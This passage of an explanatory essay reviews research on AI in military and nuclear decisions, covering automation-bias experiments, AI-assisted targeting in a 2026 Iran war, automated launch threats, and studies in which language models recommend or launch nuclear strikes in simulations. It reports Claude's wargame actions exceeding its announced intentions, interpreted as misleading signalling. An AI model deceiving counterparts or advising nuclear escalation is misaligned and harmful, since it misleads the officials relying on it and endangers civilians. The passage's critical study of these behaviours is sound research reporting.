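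There is far less public evidence about nuclear forces. Computers have processed missile warnings since the Cold War, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved one that turned out to be false. Modern AI seems to play a small part so far. Scharre and Depp found that it had low priority in the Pentagon's nuclear operations. Kahn and colleagues list nuclear command among the areas where armed forces are adding algorithms, but name no system. The closest precedent for a machine that acts alone is the Soviet Perimeter system, and even that left the last step to an officer in a bunker.

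### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Both have led to deaths. Automation bias contributed to the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which three airmen died. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

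How much trust a warning deserves depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, as well as on the system's accuracy. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of missile attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is genuine only about 1 percent of the time. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, an alarm from the same system is genuine about 91 percent of the time. An officer who always trusts the system to the same degree, however well trained, will therefore badly misjudge the alarm in at least one of these cases.

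Kahn and colleagues review earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking its output.

### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use a machine's advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to look.

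After answering, participants received a suggestion and could change their answer, except in a control condition, where they received no suggestion and their first answer was final. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing that testing and training. They also randomised whether the suggestion was correct.

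People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the chance of switching depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20 percent for people with the least, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while experts know when to question it.

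Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Participants followed a human more often than an algorithm when the adviser had extensive testing and training, but they followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was still in training.

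The experiment is large, but its main measure is only loosely connected to automation bias, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one is using advice as intended. The differences are also modest, and the survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. If the curve is real, many people who had almost no background in AI in 2022 may since have reached the middle of it, where reliance is highest.

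### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good switches from bad ones, counting it as automation bias when participants followed the algorithm's wrong advice and as algorithm aversion when they rejected its correct advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

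| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages in each column are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the advice was right and automation bias was impossible. The last row is more informative because it covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On that measure, the cadets made the mistake about one time in 12 and the public almost one time in five. The cadets also responded to advisers roughly as one would want officers to. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, and it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

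The aversion figures deserve much less weight. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed rounds in which the algorithm's advice differed from the participant's answer, but their totals look more like all the easy rounds with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 such rounds, and they report 516. If so, a cadet who was right, received matching advice from the algorithm and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

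The researchers suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were all American and mostly male, and they took the survey three years later than the public did. They were also much better at the task. In practice, they got 77 percent of answers right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it can't rule out that the cadets cared more about getting the answer right.

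Participants had little at stake, and the cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, but stress and fatigue could make them check less. The experiment also tested only one kind of error, following bad advice, so it couldn't show whether people would miss an attack because the machine gave no warning.

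The most important difference for nuclear warning is that the cadets could see the aircraft and formed an opinion before they received the machine's assessment. An officer in a warning centre may have no independent view of the missiles, so rejecting what one screen shows means relying on another. An error rate of 8 percent would also be intolerable there. If two officers each made the mistake 8.3 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would make it only about 0.7 percent of the time. But officers who share the same training and display will often be wrong together.

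Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people merely rubber-stamp a machine's advice. Even the public resisted wrong advice about four times in five. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could undo this, since officers whose army orders them to accept an algorithm's output will rubber-stamp it however well each of them can judge when to trust it.

### What Maven did in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what can happen when a machine mainly saves time. Maven, which runs on Palantir software, uses machine learning to find possible targets in images and other data and pass them quickly to commanders. Before the Iran war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

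*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 within a month. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, and planners could have prepared much of the list before the war, so this rate doesn't show how long an officer had to examine each target. The time spent on a typical target is not public.

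The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts are slightly higher. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

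Old data is the best-documented explanation. The New York Times reported on 11 March that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images showed that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that the school had since acquired public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. Investigators considered whether AI had caused the mistake, but officials thought that unlikely and suspected ordinary human error.

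Later reporting made haste look more important. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen, says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform. If these accounts are right, people overrode a correct warning from software, which is the reverse of automation bias.

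Some media reports also blame over-reliance on AI, but nobody has publicly shown what an AI system contributed to this strike. The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, old maps and poor intelligence work led the CIA to misidentify the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

AI could still have made the error more likely without making it itself. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. Campaigns against 1,000 targets would produce an average of one wrongful strike for every two such campaigns, while a campaign against 13,000 would produce six or seven. If the faster pace led reviewers to catch only a quarter of the errors, the larger campaign would produce about ten. The number of mistakes would rise even if the software made none of its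 own. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor, warning that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Software should be good at detecting signs that a target has been misidentified, such as a playground at a supposed naval building. But commanders who can skip warnings could also skip more accurate ones, so the change will help only if they must resolve any alert before approving a strike.

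### Why Minab says little about nuclear decisions

Targeting in a conventional war involves thousands of small decisions, and armed forces accept that some will be wrong. A decision to use nuclear weapons would probably be a single choice by a head of government, who would know that it could destroy the country. The United States also chose when to start the war and how fast to fight it, against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A leader responding to a missile warning would face a deadline set by someone else.

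The case shows that haste can come from inside an organisation. Nothing Iran did forced the United States to strike 1,000 targets in a day, yet by Cohen's account the pressure to supply them led senior officers to skip a check. The case doesn't show that leaders would treat a nuclear warning as carelessly as commanders treated an alert about old data.

In a conventional war between nuclear powers, an outdated record could cause inadvertent escalation. For example, American forces might hit a Chinese nuclear command post that they believed was an ordinary headquarters.

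### The Soviet Dead Hand

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers call Dead Hand, because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. Once switched on, the system would automatically pass launch authority to a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion and had lost contact with the leadership, but a human being would still have to use that authority. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add in *Delegating Destruction* that it detected explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, and that it may still operate in some form.

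A system like Perimeter could make a crisis safer in one respect. Leaders who knew that killing them would not prevent retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real, and a rival who knew it would have less reason to attack the capital. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it got only the first benefit. Schwartz and Horowitz note in their essay on automated threats that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for the United States to build its own version.

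Perimeter was hard to set off by mistake because it needed evidence of nuclear explosions as well as a broken link. But the two safeguards were not fully independent. In a conventional war, an enemy might cut the link with ordinary bombs, and then a false sensor reading or a nuclear accident would be enough to hand over launch authority. The officer in the bunker would have to decide whether to launch without being able to ask anyone if the war was nuclear.

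### Tying one's hands

Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible, but an automated system could also make a more aggressive threat believable. Suppose a nuclear power seizes a neighbour's territory and threatens to use nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes. Its opponents can retaliate in kind, so they have good reason to call the bluff.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other one has to. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Leaders have tried milder versions, such as public promises that would be embarrassing to break, but a person must still choose to launch. A computer in control of the launch won't call it off to avoid a catastrophe unless its designers program it to.

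The driver without a steering wheel makes a response certain if the other side crosses the line. In Schelling's rocking boat, by contrast, the threat works because nobody fully controls the outcome. An automated launch system would combine both kinds of threat, since it is meant to make a response certain but might also malfunction.

### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on members of the British public and the UK Parliament. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

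In one version of the scenario, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning network detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order. In the second, they also confirm that the automatic system is on. Russia suits the scenario partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

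The participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also said whether they supported attacking anyway, a measure of whether the threat worked. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
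| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Effect of automation on credibility | Up 12.3 points | Up | None; about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on support for crossing Putin's line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on expected risk of an accident | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first sample, 10.9 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when he kept control, compared with 20 percent when the machine had control. But 42 to 47 percent still supported crossing it, so automation made the threat more effective but not decisive.

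The first version of the text explicitly stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence for the second sample because a real system might include an override. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

The Members of Parliament (MPs) gave the most puzzling answers. They thought Russia was equally likely to carry out either threat, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs might find it easier to explain to voters why they had given in to an unprecedented automated threat than to a familiar one.

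Both explanations are reasonable, but Schwartz and Horowitz offered them after seeing the results. They had predicted that automation would make people back down by making the threat more credible, and among MPs that did not happen. Only 117 MPs took part, so nine percentage points is about ten people. Each MP also read both versions, which makes a small sample more useful but encourages respondents to look for a difference. Schwartz and Horowitz describe their evidence as "somewhat inconsistent", and the firmest finding is that automation made the threat more credible to the public.

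Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening, want higher military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. The first sample showed no significant change in any of these, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat pushes opinions close to their limit. A leader considering automation might therefore expect it to cause little more lasting hostility than the same threat without automation.

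The scenario also skips the hardest part of the strategy, which is proving that the machine is on. Nobody outside Russia could inspect the code that would launch its missiles, so NATO would have to judge whether the system existed and whether Putin had really given up control. Schwartz and Horowitz think the threat might keep some of its effect even if NATO had doubts, and that a test or a public announcement could strengthen it, but they did not vary the level of doubt.

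### A more believable threat and a likelier accident

Respondents in the first sample thought automation made nuclear use more likely whether or not NATO attacked. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might help the threatener by frightening the target into backing down. But this works only if backing down makes an accident less likely.

Suppose people put the chance of nuclear use at 40 percent if NATO attacks and 10 percent if it holds back, so that holding back lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. If automation raises those figures to 52 and 23 percent, holding back lowers the risk by only 29 points. The threat has become more credible, but NATO would have more reason to give in only if it expected Russia to switch the machine off afterwards. A government that wants to benefit from an automated threat therefore has to convince its opponent that the machine will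 fire if the opponent defies the threat and will be harmless if it complies. Errors in the warning system make the second promise hard to believe.

The threat may also have most of its effect on the day Putin announces it, while the machine can go wrong on every day it stays on. If the chance of a false trigger is 0.1 percent each day, the risk over a 30-day crisis is about 3 percent. If the daily chance is 1 percent, the risk is about 26 percent. The trigger in the Estonia scenario seems especially prone to error because NATO strike aircraft could take off for many reasons other than an attack, whereas Perimeter's sensors had to find signs of a nuclear explosion.

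An override would reduce the danger, but an opponent who knew about it could expect the leader to use it. The threatening government would therefore like to keep an override and persuade everyone else that none exists. Its opponent would suspect this, and might test the threat, believing that someone in Moscow could still stop the launch. If that belief was wrong, or if the override failed, a nuclear war could begin even though both governments had expected a person to prevent it.

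## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

AI could affect a nuclear decision without controlling a launch. In a crisis, an official might ask a language model to summarise intelligence, predict a rival's next move or draft a list of responses, and the head of government might then choose from that list. As far as outsiders know, no state lets a language model decide on nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will stay in control, including Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz did not count. But these statements don't cover the analysis that leaders read before they decide. Claude was already used alongside Maven in the Iran war, and experiments show that some people follow a machine's wrong advice.

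Researchers have put models in charge of states in simulated crises to see what advice they might give. The first two studies appeared in 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al.) found that most models escalated conflicts between invented nations, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al.) gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. The game had no nuclear options. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

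### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), who teaches strategy at King's College London, staged longer crises with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. One power had far more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347) and the other a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

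Each turn had four steps.

1. The model assessed the crisis and how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. Both sides' actions took effect at once, so neither model saw the other's choice before making its own.

Separating the announcement from the action let Payne look for the bluffing described by Schelling and the misperception described by Jervis. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and eight of them were concessions. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 to measure escalation, but gave the models only a description of each one.

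The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, or did anything more extreme, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps more extreme. The program disclosed the accident only to the model whose move it had changed.

The table shows how often each model reached each level, and its record against the other two. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland. Each model's percentages are out of 14 appearances, counting two when it plays itself.

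| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. These figures may slightly overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because they count every action at or above the tactical level, and two of the higher actions are only threats. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

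GPT-5.2 escalated further when it faced a deadline. In nine games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, play stopped after 12 to 20 turns and whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne suspects that its restraint comes from training in which human raters reward cautious answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome it, but he can't test this from outside OpenAI.

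Time pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines. In one, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the storylines, though he thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines caused it.

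Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by changing GPT-5.2's choices into attacks on the enemy's cities. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects that accidents in Payne's simulation could only escalate the crisis, and that his charts count the results as the model's own actions. Both objections are fair, though Payne does report the original choices. Real accidents can also prevent an attack, for example when an order fails to get through. But the escalation-only rule does show why it is dangerous to go near the top of the ladder, since a final warning was one step below full war and any accident there would start one.

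No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after nuclear actions of any kind, and 18 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both give 25 percent as the figure for actual nuclear use, but the paper's figure also covers alerts and threats.

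Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, and the game ended in seven turns. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other equally credible and avoided nuclear use for 40 turns. These were single games played in different scenarios, so it is hard to say that credibility made the difference.

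### What the rules rewarded

The scoring explains some of the escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately. Conceding therefore lost territory and gained nothing. The models did not see the formula, but they saw the results of every turn. In one game Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, but GPT-5.2 won outright by threatening strategic nuclear strikes.

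The game also left out most of what makes nuclear war frightening. Victory depended on territory, however many people died. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win before the other retaliated, even if the other had a secure second-strike capability. In Ellsberg's comparison, an attacker loses almost nothing by launching a first strike that wins the game outright. These rules make it unsurprising that nuclear threats deterred so little, and the result is weak evidence of how well such threats would deter a government that expected retaliation.

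In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a game with weaker incentives. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let them set their own aims and describe moves in their own words. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

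League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs let players set their own goals and gave them no menu of moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model could separate the two effects.

Another explanation is that the models learned to escalate from what people have written. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and their private doubts rarely appear in training data.

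The rules and the models' training may each partly explain the behaviour. Under the same scoring, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained while Claude and Gemini escalated rapidly, so the rules can't explain everything. Neither can training, since League and Dawson's players changed their behaviour when one side received a new instruction.

### Eight models and 151 scenarios

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and the technology company Scale AI, tested eight language models on 151 scenarios. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed which state the model was advising and added sentences to the text, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five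 times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

In one escalation scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. In the example Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini recommended threatening nuclear force and rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate. The table gives the results for all the escalation scenarios.

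| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
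| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 percent of each model's answers, but nuclear use alone was always under 2 percent. Across all the models, the five answers to an escalation prompt were identical only 43 percent of the time. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often.

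A model's advice on escalation also did not reliably predict its advice on other subjects. Gemini recommended no escalation in a crisis more often than any other model, but it advised against cooperating on arms control about 70 percent of the time, as did GLM. However, the models nearly always advised states without nuclear weapons not to build them.

The models' advice varied widely with the state they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan, 12 percent for China and 10 percent for the United States. GLM did so in 55 percent of its answers for North Korea. Some of this variation may reflect the states' real policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.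 Jensen and colleagues can't tell how much of the variation is justified and how much is stereotype.

The pattern also varies between tests. In CSIS's earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, two models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising France or Britain than when advising the other countries. In the nuclear benchmark, France was close to Russia, and Britain was in the middle.

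Adding pressure to the scenario had a smaller effect. In one version, the state's survival was at stake and some advisers favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models and had no statistically clear effect on the other five.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what an adviser might suggest, such as private talks or a request for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Most of the models' alternatives combined or qualified the listed options, so the format probably left out details more often than it forced a model into a completely different policy.

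### Asking in Japanese

The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt described the state's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times for every combination of four languages and three situations.

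When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was losing badly, it launched in 97 percent of the English runs and 90 percent of the Japanese ones. When neither side was ahead, the rate was 93 percent in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When the model was already winning and had no need to launch, the rate was 40 percent in English and zero in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but launched every time in French and Portuguese. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

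Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the situation where it was already winning. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. In the earlier English runs, which had no instruction about reasoning, it launched 40 percent of the time. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate, although the instruction contained nothing about aggression.

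Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. Claude's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs or millions of lives, which the prompt didn't mention. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training data, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Since the opponent couldn't retaliate, the experiment tests moral restraint rather than deterrence. The result still matters for allies, because Japanese and American officials could ask the same model about the same crisis in their own languages and receive different advice.

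### Why the results are so far apart

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's games, chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 escalation answers in the benchmark, and launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs, depending on the situation and language. Touchent limited how much the model reasoned, which may have affected its results, but most of the difference between the studies probably comes from what the researchers asked the model to do.

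Payne's results differ from the benchmark's partly because the two are measured in different units. Jensen and colleagues count individual answers, whereas Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, and an average game lasted about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice independently had a 1 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 27 percent of games would include it. At 2 percent, slightly more than the highest rate in the benchmark, about 47 percent would. To reach 95 percent of games, the rate would have to be about 9 percent per choice. Repetition can therefore account for up to about half of Payne's figure, but his players must also have reached the nuclear level several times as often per decision as the models in the benchmark.

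The design of the tests probably explains much of the remaining difference. Payne's players faced an opponent, had a record of its broken promises and could see when they were losing. In the benchmark, a model gave its advice once and never learned what happened next, so it faced no consequences for restraint. Depending on the model, 32 to 58 percent of answers to the benchmark's escalation questions recommended no escalation. Touchent's game encouraged nuclear use most strongly because launching guaranteed a win.

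Officials seeking advice from a model in a real crisis would probably use it in a way that falls between Payne's games and the benchmark. They would ask a series of questions as the crisis developed, usually with a goal in mind. If League and Dawson are right, the wording of that goal could greatly affect the advice. The same model might give more dangerous options to an official who asked how to get a rival out of disputed territory than to one who asked how to end the crisis.

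### How far anyone could predict the advice

A government needs to predict both its own systems and its rival's responses, and the benchmark is more informative about its own systems. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in response to a particular question. An official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The two could reach different conclusions about what the model advises.

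Some of this variation came from the test itself. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets chance affect the model's choice of words, and they shuffled the order of the options. A government could choose a setting that gave steadier answers, but those answers could still be bad. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI player leading France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This made France's move easy to predict, but the model seemed to be copying the historical record.

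Payne's games also tested how well each side could predict the other. He counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 50 points of the opponent's actual score. Claude's forecasts were accurate 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. This test was more lenient for conventional actions, most of which are only about 10 points apart, than for nuclear ones, which are much further apart. A forecast of a border incursion counted as accurate even if the opponent chose all-out conventional war, while a forecast of a limited nuclear strike counted as wrong if the opponent chose the next step up, a nuclear attack on a homeland base.

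The same scale may exaggerate Payne's best-known finding about deception. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust and then exploiting it. At low levels, though, an action could be several steps away from the announcement and still count as a match. The scoring doesn't explain why Claude's mismatched actions at higher levels were almost always more aggressive than announced, so Payne may still be right that Claude's signals were misleading.

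The worst forecasting errors involved GPT-5.2 under a deadline. In two games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 made its most extreme moves immediately afterwards. A government that had studied GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have made the same mistake, and a real crisis is likely to have deadlines.

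None of the three studies shows whether models are more warlike than people. Payne's games had no human players, so they do not support the claim in the newsletter *Import AI 446* (Clark, 2026) that the models used nuclear weapons more often than humans in the same scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but gave them no nuclear options. The human teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame rarely planned a nuclear attack, but they faced a different crisis and made only one plan for it, so their choices cannot be fairly compared with those in Payne's games or in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a large and varied group. No one knows whether five experts would agree on the benchmark's questions more often than five runs of a model.

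The models in these studies are also no longer the strongest, and none of the three studies covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. Payne sees some continuity between generations. In an earlier tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, older OpenAI models also played trustingly and an older Gemini played ruthlessly. But even closely related models can behave very differently. In Touchent's English runs with neither side ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company and generation, never did. An armed force that had tested one of them would still have to test the other before relying on it.

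## How misperception drives crises, and what AI adds

An armed force that tests a language model before relying on it still can't test how a frightened rival will interpret the actions that follow. States were misreading warnings and one another long before AI. The best-known false alarms of the nuclear age include those caused by a training tape, a faulty circuit, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket.

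### American false alarms

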